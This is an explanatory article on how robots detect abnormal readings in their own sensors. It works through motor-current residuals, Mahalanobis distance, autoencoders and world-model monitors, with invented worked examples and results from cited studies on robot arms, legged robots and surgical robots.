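# How robots detect abnormal readings in their own sensors

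## What a robot measures about itself and how a reading becomes an alarm

Self-monitoring is the part of a robot's software that checks whether the robot's sensor readings look the way they should. Engineers first record the robot while it works properly. The software uses these recordings, called nominal data, to build a model of normal readings. Once the robot is in use, a program called the monitor compares each new reading with the model and raises an alarm when the difference is too large. Walking robots, cars and spacecraft use the same method, but it is easiest to see in a robot arm bolted to a table.

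### The sensors

Most of the readings come from proprioceptive sensors, which measure the robot's own body. Encoders measure the angle of each joint. Other sensors measure the current each motor draws, which is roughly proportional to the torque, or turning force, the motor produces. Some arms also have torque sensors in the joints or a force sensor at the wrist, though *FACTR 2* (2026), a paper on estimating force from motor current, notes that typically only expensive models include these. Thermometers measure the temperature of the joints, and inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation.

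A single robot arm produces a lot of data about itself. For *The voraus-AD Dataset for Anomaly Detection in Robot Applications* (2023), Brockmann, Rudolph and colleagues recorded 130 signals, 500 times a second, from a six-axis arm that picked cans off a conveyor belt, without adding sensors. Many of these signals are commands or calculated values, which a monitor can also use because the difference between where the controller sent a joint and where the joint went is often informative.

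A robot's built-in signals are not always enough. In the case study of *VARADE* (2024), frequent data requests made a KUKA arm stutter, so the researchers fitted an inertial sensor to each of its seven joints and an energy meter to its power supply. The same monitor can also use images from outward-facing cameras. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) compares live images with images from nominal runs, and *Multimodal Anomaly Detection with a Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) pairs a model of force and torque readings with one that checks camera images.

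### From a motor current to an alarm

Take an arm that slowly lifts a box, and look only at the shoulder motor. The numbers here are invented, and they ignore the ordinary friction of a healthy joint. The arm weighs 8 kg, with its centre of mass 0.4 m from the shoulder. The box weighs 5 kg and sits 0.8 m out. When the arm is at an angle $\theta$ from horizontal, gravity loads the shoulder with a torque of

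$$\tau = 9.81 \times (8 \times 0.4 + 5 \times 0.8) \times \cos\theta \approx 70.6 \cos\theta \ \text{newton-metres (Nm)}.$$

If each ampere produces 10 Nm at the joint, the motor should draw 7.1 A when the arm is horizontal, 3.5 A when it is 60 degrees below horizontal, and no current when it hangs straight down.

Now suppose that dirt in the gearbox adds 8 Nm of friction. The arm still follows its path, because the controller raises the current to keep it there. Brockmann and colleagues describe exactly this effect of gear wear, and it means that the joint angle alone gives no hint of the trouble. The current does. At 60 degrees below horizontal the sensor measures 4.3 A. The model predicts 3.5 A from the angle and the load. The difference, 0.8 A, is the residual. To turn it into an anomaly score, the monitor divides it by the typical size of residuals in the nominal data, say 0.1 A:

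$$s = \frac{|i - \hat{\imath}|}{\sigma} = \frac{|4.3 - 3.5|}{0.1} = 8,$$

where $i$ is the measured current, $\hat{\imath}$ the predicted one and $\sigma$ the typical residual. If the threshold is 4, the monitor raises an alarm, and the robot slows down, stops or calls a technician, depending on what its designers chose. *Proprioceptive Robot Collision Detection through Gaussian Process Regression* (2019) uses this same signal, measured minus predicted motor current, to detect collisions. Other monitors fold dozens of signals into one score, but the steps are the same.

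A simpler monitor would skip the prediction and check the raw current against one fixed range. To stay quiet on a healthy arm, that range has to cover every pose, so it must run from 0 to 7.1 A with some margin, say from −0.5 to 7.5 A. Here is what happens to the worn joint as the arm lifts the box:

| Arm position | Expected current | Current with the worn joint | Fixed range | Residual of 0.8 A |
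|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight down | 0 A | 0.8 A | no alarm | alarm |
| 60° below horizontal | 3.5 A | 4.3 A | no alarm | alarm |
| 30° below horizontal | 6.1 A | 6.9 A | no alarm | alarm |
| Horizontal | 7.1 A | 7.9 A | alarm | alarm |

The fixed range catches the fault only within about 18 degrees of horizontal. It never catches the fault when the hand is empty, because the arm alone needs at most 3.1 A. A current sensor stuck at zero would pass the range check in every pose.

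Hornung, Urbanek and colleagues argued in *Model-free robot anomaly detection* (2014) that the acceptable values for real arms depend so strongly on pose that fixed limits must be unacceptably wide to avoid frequent false alarms. The hardware's own torque limits are wider still. *Feasibility Distance Fields for Heterogeneous Constraints in Robot Configuration Space* (2026) gives the example of the UR5e, an arm rated for 5 kg. When the arm is holding still, a load under about 12 kg does not bring it to its torque limits in any pose, so an alarm set at those limits would miss a load of twice the rating.

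The model needs the right inputs to predict a reading accurately. The torque needed to hold an arm still depends on the payload as well as the posture. If the model in the example wrongly assumed the hand was empty, a healthy arm would show a residual of 3.9 A when horizontal, and a score of 39. *The Dynamic Model of the UR10 Robot and its ROS2 Integration* (2025) tested the same mistake on a real arm. The researchers attached a robotic hand, ran a trajectory and compared the torque computed from measured currents with the model's estimate. The error grew when the model left out the hand.

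### Fault, anomaly and failure

A fault is a defect in a part. An anomaly is a reading unlike the nominal data. A failure is a task not done, or harm caused. They often come together, which is why people use the words interchangeably, but each can occur alone:

- **Fault only.** The brake that should hold the arm during a power cut has worn out. The power stays on all day, so no reading changes and every box arrives.
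- **Anomaly only.** Someone packs a box more heavily than any box in the nominal data. The current rises, nothing is broken, and the box arrives.
- **Failure only.** Someone has put the wrong label on a box, and the robot carries it smoothly to the wrong shelf.

A monitor is worth having for cases like the worn shoulder joint, which is a fault and an anomaly but not yet a failure.

The standard definitions differ a little. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), reserves "failure" for a permanent loss of function. By that standard, an arm that drops one box and carries on has only malfunctioned. NASA's draft handbook on fault management for spacecraft (2012) defines an anomaly as unexpected performance, a failure as unacceptable performance, and a fault as the cause of a failure. NASA's broader definition of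 failure suits robots better, but its definition of a fault is more awkward because a good monitor finds the defect before any failure has occurred.

The monitor directly detects only anomalies, which may or may not be caused by a fault. In one test by Hornung and colleagues, an undamaged arm ran faster than it had during training, and one version of their detector flagged 19.8% of the readings.

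### How good is a monitor?

The false alarm rate is the share of normal cases that raise an alarm, so it depends on what counts as a case. A monitor that makes 100 checks a second and gives a false alarm on only one check in 10,000 will still interrupt the robot about every 100 seconds, or about 288 times in an eight-hour shift. A rate per episode, meaning per complete run of a task, is easier to interpret.

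The detection rate is the share of real anomalies that raise an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of normal episodes that do. When anomalies are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detection rate is high and the false alarm rate is low. For example, if one episode in 1,000 is anomalous, the detection rate is 90% and the false alarm rate is 2%, then 1,000 episodes produce about 20 false alarms and at most one correct alarm.

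Detection delay is the time from the start of the anomaly to the alarm. Measuring it requires knowing when the anomaly started. In *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (2025), Grambow, Fenner and colleagues had an operator mark that moment by hand. Some delay comes from the physics. When the arm in Brockmann and colleagues' experiment lost its can, the torque in one joint wobbled briefly, but the strongest evidence came slightly later, as the arm moved on without the can's weight.

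Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies and also causes more false alarms, so two monitors are hard to compare at any single setting. AUROC gets around this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Say two anomalous runs score 5 and 9, and three normal runs score 1, 2 and 6. That makes six pairs, and the anomalous run scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. (The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate for every possible threshold.)

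Brockmann and colleagues used it to compare seven methods on 12 types of anomaly. One simple method measures the distance from each run to the most similar training run. It scored 0.75 at detecting added friction in a joint, and their own neural network scored 0.97. The network averaged 0.94 over all 12 types, but the ranking of methods depended on the type of anomaly. The simple method got a perfect score at detecting that the gripper had missed the can, while the network scored 0.95 and another fairly sophisticated method scored only 0.71.

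How well a monitor detects failures also depends on the task. Grambow and colleagues report AUROC above 0.96 for failures in plugging in a cable and driving screws, but in polishing their monitor reliably detected only severe failures. A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable threshold, because it includes performance at thresholds nobody would choose, such as those that produce constant false alarms.

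### Why monitors learn from nominal data alone

An alternative is to train a classifier on labelled examples of each fault. A classifier can name the fault, but the examples are hard to get. As Brockmann and colleagues point out, a new installation has no recorded faults. The few that occur later never cover everything that wear, a changing environment or a chain of small errors might produce.

Staging faults for tests is slow and somewhat artificial. In Moore and Sawyer's *High-Frequency Sensor Signals from a One-Year Long Accelerated Wear Test* (2025), wearing down a single joint of one industrial arm took a year, even with accelerated wear. Hornung and colleagues object that deliberately breaking a part does not reproduce the effects of wear. They instead changed the arm's speed, load or controller, and gently hit it. Brockmann and colleagues strapped foam around a joint to imitate friction.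 These are reasonable substitutes, but a classifier trained on the foam data might well learn to recognise effects specific to the foam rather than those of a real fault.

Data from normal operation are easier to collect than fault data, since a robot produces them whenever it does its job. A monitor can be trained on these data alone, with staged faults used only to test it. *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments* (2026) takes this approach with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses readings and then reconstructs them. The researchers trained it only on data from an undamaged four-legged robot and kept the recordings with damaged limbs for validation and testing. An alarm from a monitor trained this way does not identify the fault.

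Physics offers another way to predict normal readings. For a moving arm that touches nothing, the motors must supply a torque of

$$\tau_f = M(q)\ddot{q} + C(q,\dot{q})\dot{q} + g(q) + \tau_{\text{other}}.$$

Here $q$ stands for the joint angles, and the dots mark their speed and acceleration. The first term accounts for accelerating the arm, the second for the forces its moving parts exert on one another, the third for holding it up against gravity, and the last for friction and whatever else remains. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) applies a version of this equation to legged robots. Its method compares the robot's actual momentum with the momentum the equations predict. The residual stays near zero until something pushes on the robot, and the method declares a collision once the residual passes a threshold.

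Physics-based detection needs far fewer recordings, and its residual has a clear meaning. Its weakness is that any effect missing from the equations also ends up in the residual. *FACTR 2* lists friction that depends on past motion, play in the gears, and drives that behave differently when warm. The paper replaces the equations with a neural network trained on ten minutes of motion without contact. On a Franka arm moving freely, where the residual should be zero, the average error was 0.41 Nm for the network and 2.43 Nm for a physics-based estimator. With an error of 2.43 Nm, a defect that changes the residual by 1 Nm would probably go unnoticed. The network was designed to measure contact forces, not faults, and a more carefully tuned physics model might close some of the gap.

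Hornung and colleagues raise a different problem with physical models, which can reveal only faults that disturb the relations they contain. If a slipping gear drives up the current, a model that relates only joint angles and hand position will not detect the fault until it causes further damage.

### Where the method comes from

The basic scheme dates from May 1924, when Walter Shewhart wrote a memo proposing what became the control chart. An engineer plots a measurement from a production line over time, with a centre line at the average and a limit on each side, usually three standard deviations away. A point outside the limits is a reason to look for a cause. This works well for a process that is supposed to stay constant, but a robot arm's normal readings change as it lifts boxes.

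Control engineers replaced the fixed centre line with a prediction from a mathematical model of the machine. Willsky's *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975) compares several such methods, including statistical tests on the difference between predicted and measured values. Isermann's *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis* explains that the more advanced methods were meant to detect small faults early, and to detect faults while a machine is changing state or inside a control loop. The worn shoulder joint is a fault inside a control loop.

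In the early 1990s, Visinsky, Walker and Cavallaro drew up a fault tree for a robot, a diagram of where failures can start and how they spread, and tested detection schemes on simulated failures. In *Adaptive Fault Detection and Tolerance for Robots* (1994), they varied the alarm threshold with the robot's pose and motion. In 2014, Hornung and colleagues built a detector that learned valid combinations of readings from an arm in normal operation instead of using a physical model. Researchers then tested their learned monitors mostly on private recordings, which others could not check. Brockmann and colleagues released their 2,122 recorded runs partly to change that.

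## Learning what normal readings look like

In the worn shoulder joint example, the anomaly score came from one current and one prediction. A real arm produces dozens of signals, called channels, and a fault may appear in any one of them or only in how several change together. Engineers have five main ways to combine these readings into a single score, ranging from a one-line formula to neural networks with hundreds of thousands of adjustable weights. The more complex methods can capture more complicated patterns of normal behaviour, but they do not always detect faults better.

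### One range per channel

The simplest method looks at each channel alone. Engineers calculate the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of channel $i$ in the nominal data. The monitor measures how far the current reading $x_i$ is from that mean and takes the largest deviation as the anomaly score:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad s = \max_i |z_i|.$$

A threshold of 3 gives every channel a fixed range of three standard deviations on either side of its mean, as in Shewhart's control chart. The calculation takes almost no time, and an engineer can see at once which channel set off the alarm. This method works well for crude faults, such as an unplugged sensor that returns an impossible value.

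Fixed ranges have to be wide enough for every pose, and they cause more frequent false alarms as the number of channels grows. A normally distributed reading falls outside a three-sigma range in 0.27% of checks, so with 130 independent channels, at least one would fall outside its range in about 30% of checks.

### Channels that change together

Separate ranges also don't capture how one channel depends on another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the arm carries boxes of various weights, and the monitor reads the shoulder and elbow currents each time the arm passes through a particular pose. The shoulder motor draws 6.0 A on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 A, and the elbow motor draws 3.0 A, with a standard deviation of 0.2 A. A heavier box raises both currents, so the two are correlated, with a coefficient of 0.95.

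One day the shoulder draws 6.6 A and the elbow 2.7 A. Each reading is within its normal range, only 1.5 standard deviations from its mean. But the shoulder current fits a heavy box and the elbow current fits a light one. Friction in the shoulder joint could produce this combination.

The Mahalanobis distance catches it. This is the distance of a set of readings from the average, in standard deviations, after allowing for correlation:

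$$D(\mathbf{x}) = \sqrt{(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ lists the current readings, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ lists their means, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each channel varies and how strongly each pair varies together. For two channels with correlation $\rho$, the formula becomes

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{2.25 + 4.275 + 2.25}{0.0975}} \approx 9.5.$$

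If the elbow had drawn 3.3 A, as it should with a heavy box, the distance would have been 1.5. A threshold of 3 easily separates the two cases. If normal readings follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, only about 1% of normal pairs exceed that threshold.

The threshold has to grow with the number of channels, because the average squared distance of a normal reading equals the number of channels. With 50 channels, a normal reading typically has a distance of about 7, the square root of 50.

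Lin, Khalastchi and Kaminka, in *Detecting Anomalies in Unmanned Vehicles Using the Mahalanobis Distance*, applied the method to a commercial drone with 56 channels and a vacuum-cleaning robot with 22. They argue that the distance fails with this many channels because the nominal data would have to contain every possible combination of readings. This overstates the difficulty, since a Gaussian model of 50 channels needs only 50 means and 1,275 variances and covariances. But the covariance matrix has no inverse if the recordings contain fewer independent readings than there are channels. And when two channels are nearly identical, the inverse contains very large numbers, so a tiny difference between those channels produces a very large distance.

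Lin and colleagues avoid this by searching the nominal data for groups of channels that depend on one another, typically two or three channels per group, and calculating a separate distance for each group. They tested the method on drone recordings in which a sensor dropped to zero or froze at one value. They also tied the vacuum robot to a loaded cart with slack fishing line, and stuck a coin to one of its wheels so that it bumped off course about every five seconds. The method detected deviations on both vehicles.

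A single Gaussian also can't describe curved relations between readings, however much data it is fitted to. Suppose the arm with its 5 kg box swings evenly between straight down and straight up. The angle completely determines the expected current, which is $7.1\cos\theta$. But the correlation between angle and current is zero, because the current rises on the way to horizontal and falls by the same amount afterwards. The Mahalanobis distance therefore combines how far each reading is from its own mean, without checking whether the current matches the angle. If the current sensor sticks at zero while the arm is horizontal, where the motor should draw 7.1 A, the distance is only 2.1, and a threshold of 3 produces no alarm.

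### Compressing and reconstructing the readings

An autoencoder can learn curved relations like this one, and relations among many channels over time. Grambow and colleagues used the following steps to monitor factory robots:

1. The monitor collects the latest readings from all channels in a sliding window. After a preliminary search, the researchers chose windows of 100 readings, or 0.2 seconds at 500 readings a second. With 20 channels, such a window would contain 2,000 numbers.
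2. The encoder, made of three layers of 30 artificial neurons, compresses the window into 15 numbers. These form the narrow middle layer.
3. The decoder, a mirror image of the encoder, expands the 15 numbers into a full window again.
4. The monitor compares the reconstruction with the original, one channel at a time.
5. The window moves forward by one reading, and the process repeats.

The score for channel $i$ is the average size of the error over the $T$ readings in the window:

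$$L_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |x_t(i) - x'_t(i)|,$$

where $x_t(i)$ is the measured value and $x'_t(i)$ the reconstructed one. Each channel has its own threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm when any score exceeds its threshold. Training adjusts the weights of the network until it reconstructs windows from nominal runs as accurately as possible. The researchers used a variational autoencoder, whose encoder produces a range of plausible values for each middle number instead of a single value. In their tests it did better than a plain autoencoder.

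The two motor currents show why a narrow middle layer should reconstruct unfamiliar patterns badly. The smallest useful autoencoder for them has a single number in the middle. Since the currents normally rise and fall together, the best choice for that number is the average of the two deviations, $m = (z_1+z_2)/2$, which is effectively an estimate of the box's weight. The decoder then sets both deviations equal to $m$, so it can describe any normal pair but cannot reproduce a difference between the two deviations. A heavy box, with currents of 6.6 A and 3.3 A, gives $m = 1.5$ and a perfect reconstruction. The suspicious pair, 6.6 A and 2.7 A, gives $m = 0$, and the decoder returns 6.0 A and 3.0 A, which is wrong by 0.6 A in one channel and 0.3 A in the other.

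The same little network has two weaknesses that also affect large ones. First, a high error in a channel is a poor guide to where the fault lies. Here only the shoulder is faulty, but half of the error, measured in standard deviations, appears in the elbow channel. Grambow and colleagues found the same problem on real robots, where a part that was out of place often caused the worst errors in channels unrelated to the position of the robot's hand. Second, the network reconstructs some anomalies perfectly, such as the currents of 8.4 A and 4.2 A produced by a box far too heavy for the job, so no error threshold can catch them.

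*Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments* uses a small autoencoder that compresses four readings (the position and speed of one leg and the currents of two hip motors) to two numbers. With the left front leg damaged, the monitor flagged 99.9% of the damaged samples but also 15.6% of the undamaged ones. For a damaged right front leg, the figures were 96.9% and 17.5%. The researchers chose thresholds to favour catching damage over avoiding false alarms. At the robot's 60 samples a second, a 15.6% rate means about nine false alarms a second, so a usable version would have to combine many samples before raising an alarm.

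### Does the middle layer have to be narrow?

The usual argument for the narrow layer is that without it, the network would learn to copy its input, so every reading, normal or not, would have an error of zero. Yong and Brintrup (2022) tested this in *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?* by widening the middle layer, adding connections that bypass it, or both.

The networks did not learn to copy. In a test with photographs of objects and animals as normal and pictures of house numbers as anomalous, the best AUROC was 0.70 with a narrow layer and 0.85 without. The differences were much smaller on industrial sensor data. The best AUROC for detecting deterioration in a hydraulic test rig was 0.938 with the narrow layer and 0.963 without, and for detecting defective forged parts it was 0.847 with and 0.855 without. The researchers suggest that the neurons' curved responses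 and the ordinary training procedure already make exact copying hard to learn. The two-current example still fairly describes how a narrow layer works, but other restrictions can evidently prevent copying too.

Kang, You and colleagues (2025), in *A real-time anomaly detection method for robots*, made the middle layer of their autoencoder twice the size of the input, although it is usually smaller than the input. During training, they penalised large weights in the encoder so that only a few connections carried most of the information. They tested the network on Brockmann and colleagues' recordings of an arm moving cans, using only the 12 torque signals. To score a window, they added up its reconstruction errors, subtracted the average total for normal windows and divided by the standard deviation. The AUROC, averaged over the 12 types of anomaly, was 0.89, compared with 0.84 for Brockmann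 and colleagues' network on the same signals. Scoring a window took less than a millisecond on a desktop computer with a graphics card.

The choice of channels mattered as much as the choice of network. With joint angles alone, the AUROC of Kang and colleagues' autoencoder fell to 0.61, which fits the earlier example, where the controller hid the friction from the angle sensor. Motor currents gave 0.74 overall but 0.99 for a fault in the timing of those currents, for which torques gave only 0.76. Extra channels help only if the model can handle them. With all 130 signals, the autoencoder's AUROC also fell, to 0.77, while Brockmann and colleagues' network improved to 0.92.

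### Three factory tasks

Grambow and colleagues tested whether one method would work on three quite different jobs. In the first, a robot arm picked up a plug and pushed it onto a connector on an electric stove. It followed a control program learned from human demonstrations, so its path and timing varied from run to run. In the second, a robot drove screws into a battery housing along a preset path. In the third, a robot polished aluminium castings with a steady contact force. The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each job on force, torque, position and speed readings, and on gripper position where available. They recorded 20 normal runs of plug insertion, 140 of screwing and 30 of polishing, and another 140 runs with staged faults.

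The force range in this table is the average difference between the highest and lowest force in a run. F1 measures performance at one threshold by combining the detection rate $R$ with the precision $P$, the share of alarms that are correct, as $2PR/(P+R)$. The left F1 column uses thresholds set from nominal data alone, and the right one uses the best threshold for each fault, chosen using the fault recordings.

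| Task and fault | Force range | AUROC | F1, nominal data only | F1, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plug insertion** (normal: 7 N) | | | | |
| Someone pushes the arm | 8 N | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Plug is rotated | 11 N | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Stove part is out of place | 6 N | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Connector is the wrong size | 11 N | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Plug is missing | very low | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
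| **Screwing** (normal: 37 N) | | | | |
| Screw is missing | 27 N | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Hole is blocked | 31 N | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Screwdriver misses the hole | 32 N | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Hole has no thread | 33 N | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| **Polishing** (normal: 28 N) | | | | |
| Someone pushes the arm | 36 N | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Surface is too rough | 28 N | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Sandpaper has the wrong grit | 32 N | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.93 |
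| Part is up to 3 cm out of place | 28 N | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Hard obstacle on the surface | 31 N | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The paper's headline AUROC of above 0.96 holds for five of the nine faults in plug insertion and screwing. Much of the remaining difference between faults comes from how much each one changes the forces relative to their normal variation. A rotated plug raised the force range from 7 N to 11 N in a task where forces normally vary little. In polishing, forces vary a lot even without a fault, and a rough surface or a displaced part left the range at 28 N, so a monitor that relies heavily on force has little evidence of either fault.

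Force range does not fully explain the results. Pushing the arm during plug insertion barely changed the average, because the push was short compared with the whole run, yet the AUROC was 1.00. The missing screw is harder to explain, because it caused the largest change in force of all the screwing faults, yet the monitor did hardly better than guessing. The monitor detected a missing plug almost perfectly, which may be partly because the gripper's fingers close further when there is no plug between them. Labeling errors may also have contributed, since the researchers suspect that the operator sometimes marked these two faults before they had affected the readings.

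An AUROC below 0.5 is worse than guessing. With the wrong sandpaper, the AUROC was 0.16, which means a faulty case scored lower than a normal one about 84% of the time, so the autoencoder reconstructed faulty polishing better than normal polishing. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.84, but an engineer with only nominal data cannot know that the score needs reversing.

A poorly placed threshold can produce a low F1 even when the anomaly score is good. When someone pushed the arm during plug insertion, the score separated normal from anomalous readings almost perfectly, but the threshold set from nominal data gave an F1 of just 0.51. The best threshold gave 0.99. A high F1 can also be misleading. Three polishing faults have a best F1 of 0.93 despite an AUROC below 0.25. If 87% of the test cases are anomalous, a monitor that always raises an alarm also gets 0.93. Grambow and colleagues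 suspect that F1 gives too little weight to false alarms here.

On the plug task, the AUROC over all the faults together rose from 0.73 with 2 demonstrations to 0.85 with 5 and 0.86 with 10, then fell to 0.78 with 15 or all 20. The researchers suggest that the extra demonstrations contained more variation, which made normal and anomalous readings harder to tell apart. With so few demonstrations, a couple of odd ones could also have caused the drop. By contrast, Kang and colleagues' AUROC rose from 0.76 with an eighth of their 948 training runs to 0.87 with all of them.

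Window length had a larger effect. For the misplaced stove part, windows of 500 readings, or one second of data, gave an AUROC of 0.78, while windows of 50 or 100 gave less than 0.4. The longer windows probably contain enough of the approach and contact to show that contact came at the wrong time. In live runs, the monitor raised false alarms when the robot started from a different pose.

### Predicting the next reading

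An autoencoder has already received the reading that it reconstructs. A predictive model has to work out the reading in advance, from recent readings $\mathbf{x}$ and the commands $\mathbf{a}$ sent to the motors. The score is then the size of the prediction error:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{t+1} = f(\mathbf{x}_{t-H+1},\dots,\mathbf{x}_t,\ \mathbf{a}_{t-H+1},\dots,\mathbf{a}_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = \lVert \mathbf{x}_{t+1} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{t+1}\rVert,$$

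where $H$ is the number of past steps the model uses. A predictive model can check whether the robot responds properly to its commands. Suppose the arm receives a command to move and stays still. Each reading is normal for a stationary arm, and only the combination with the command is wrong.

Models that predict the next reading can also have the copying problem. At 500 readings a second, each reading is nearly the same as the one before, so a model that repeats the last reading has a small error even during a fault. Predicting further ahead makes copying less effective.

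A world model predicts camera images and other readings from a robot's actions. Ward, Ho and colleagues built one for a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre (*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, 2026). A technician controlled the robot from more than 7,000 miles away. The main failure was a dropped cable.

The model receives images from cameras at the two grippers, 52 readings from the robot's body and 41 motor and gripper commands. A network that NVIDIA had already trained on video compresses the images first, so the researchers had to train only about 570,000 weights of their own. For each number in the compressed description of the next moment, the model predicts a mean and a standard deviation. That gives two possible anomaly scores. One is the prediction error. The other is the model's uncertainty, the average of all the predicted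 standard deviations:

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sigma_k.$$

The uncertainty score is based on the idea that a model trained only on successful runs makes less certain predictions in unfamiliar situations. The monitor smooths the score over time and compares the highest smoothed value in each run with a threshold.

The researchers used 83 nominal runs for training and validation, 7 for setting the threshold, and 7 nominal runs and 9 failures for the test. They repeated the threshold setting and evaluation 32 times with different divisions of the nominal runs they had held back. All the methods in this table used the same procedure, with thresholds meant to pass 85% of normal runs:

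| Anomaly score | Normal runs passed | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|
| World model, uncertainty | 87.9% | 95.1% |
| World model, prediction error | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| Autoencoder, reconstruction error | 80.6% | 45.8% |
| Autoencoder, distance to nearest safe example | 80.7% | 55.2% |
| Smoothness of the motion | 64.7% | 25.3% |
| Random scores | 55.3% | 25.7% |

The gap between the world model and the plain autoencoder is large, but the test included only nine failures. One extra detection is therefore worth 11 percentage points, and the difference between uncertainty and prediction error is less than one failure. Even the uncertainty score raised a false alarm in about 12% of normal runs. The researchers also tested the model in simulation, where a robot had to push a T-shaped block into place. The model's uncertainty scores were generally higher when they changed the block's colour or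 reduced its friction, with 512 failed runs for each kind of change.

Ward and colleagues argue that uncertainty is the better score because a prediction can turn out right by luck even in a strange situation. However, the model calculates its uncertainty before the next reading arrives, so that reading does not affect the score until it becomes part of the history. The uncertainty score therefore reacts late if a sensor suddenly fails in an otherwise familiar situation.

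A larger test reached a very different result. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, trained a world model on successful runs of four surgical tasks, such as picking up a needle and pulling back tissue. Two of the tasks were in simulation and two on real robots with synthetic tissue. They tested the model on 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones, and calculated three scores from the same wrist-camera model:

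| Anomaly score | Failures detected | False alarms, per successful run |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| Prediction error | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| Improbability of the observed outcome | 95.6% | 2.5% |

The improbability score measures how unlikely the new image is under the model's forecast. If the forecast were a simple Gaussian, this would amount to dividing each squared error by its predicted variance. An error of a given size therefore raises the score more when the outcome should be easy to predict than when many outcomes are normal. The first worked example similarly divided the residual by its typical size.

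These results do not directly refute the data-centre study. Huang and colleagues estimated uncertainty from the spread of 16 sampled predictions, whereas Ward and colleagues trained their model to output standard deviations directly. The tasks and failures also differ. But the method detected 95% of failures in one study and 4% in another, so it needs testing on each new robot.

Two findings from the surgical study matter for any predictive monitor. The detection rate dropped from 95.6% to 83.4% when the monitor didn't receive the robot's commands as an input. The monitor also detected 98.7% of the failures that the researchers induced but only 87.8% of those that occurred naturally, so tests with staged faults may make a monitor look better than it is.

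### Distance to familiar examples

The remaining method compares the current readings with stored examples of normal operation. The simplest version measures the distance to the nearest example directly, but raw readings make poor comparisons. If the arm starts to lift a box a tenth of a second later than usual, every reading differs from the stored one, even though the movement is the same. Engineers therefore use a neural network $\phi$ to turn each reading, window or image into a shorter list of numbers, called features, and measure distances between those:

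$$s(\mathbf{x}) = \min_j \lVert \phi(\mathbf{x}) - \phi(\mathbf{x}_j)\rVert,$$

where the $\mathbf{x}_j$ are the stored nominal examples. Ideally, the network gives similar features to a prompt lift and a late one, and different features to a lift with a worn joint. Nothing guarantees this when the network learned its features for some other purpose.

Measuring distances in feature space has had mixed results. In the data-centre study, distance in an autoencoder's feature space detected 55.2% of failures. Reconstruction error detected 45.8%, and the world model detected far more than either. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* uses feature distances to compare camera images while an arm reaches for a door handle. In one example, the monitor missed a collision between the robot's hand and the handle.

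Some newer systems still use a world model's features but no longer train on nominal data alone. *Foresight* (2026) feeds a world model's predicted features into a second network, which learns from runs labelled as successes or failures. *FARM* (2026) leaves an existing world model unchanged and trains only a small detector that reads its internal state. This approach may produce features better suited to detecting failures, but it requires examples of failure, which a new robot lacks. The large models are also slow. *Foresight* lists the computation required as an obstacle to running the monitor on the robot itself, especially in tasks that need fast reactions.

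### What nominal data must cover

All five methods treat unfamiliar readings as suspicious, so the nominal data have to include every condition that should not cause an alarm. Leaving a condition out typically leads to false alarms, like those from new starting poses in the plug task. For the door-handle task, *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* collected 3,700 images by varying the starting position by hand and adding recordings in which a person steered the arm.

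Rare but harmless events can trigger false alarms. The data-centre robot sometimes reached for a cable and gave up, which was not a failure. These attempts made up only a small part of the training data, and the model's uncertainty usually rose during them. Ward and colleagues also warn that a harmless change in the background colour could trigger an alarm. More recordings of ordinary successful runs would not fix either problem, because the training data needs more examples of unusual but harmless events.

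The data should also cover all stages of the task and the transitions between them. The researchers studying the four-legged robot removed readings taken while it stood still, so that the autoencoder could learn its bounding gait. That makes sense if the monitor runs only during that gait, but if it also ran while the robot was standing, normal readings could look anomalous.

Who or what controls the robot during the recordings also matters. Huang and colleagues compared human demonstrations with successful runs by the robot's own control program. The program's runs had median anomaly scores 2% to 8% lower, and the scores were up to 61% less spread out. A threshold set from the demonstrations would therefore have been somewhat too high for the robot working by itself. The researchers trained their detector on the demonstrations but set the threshold using the program's runs.

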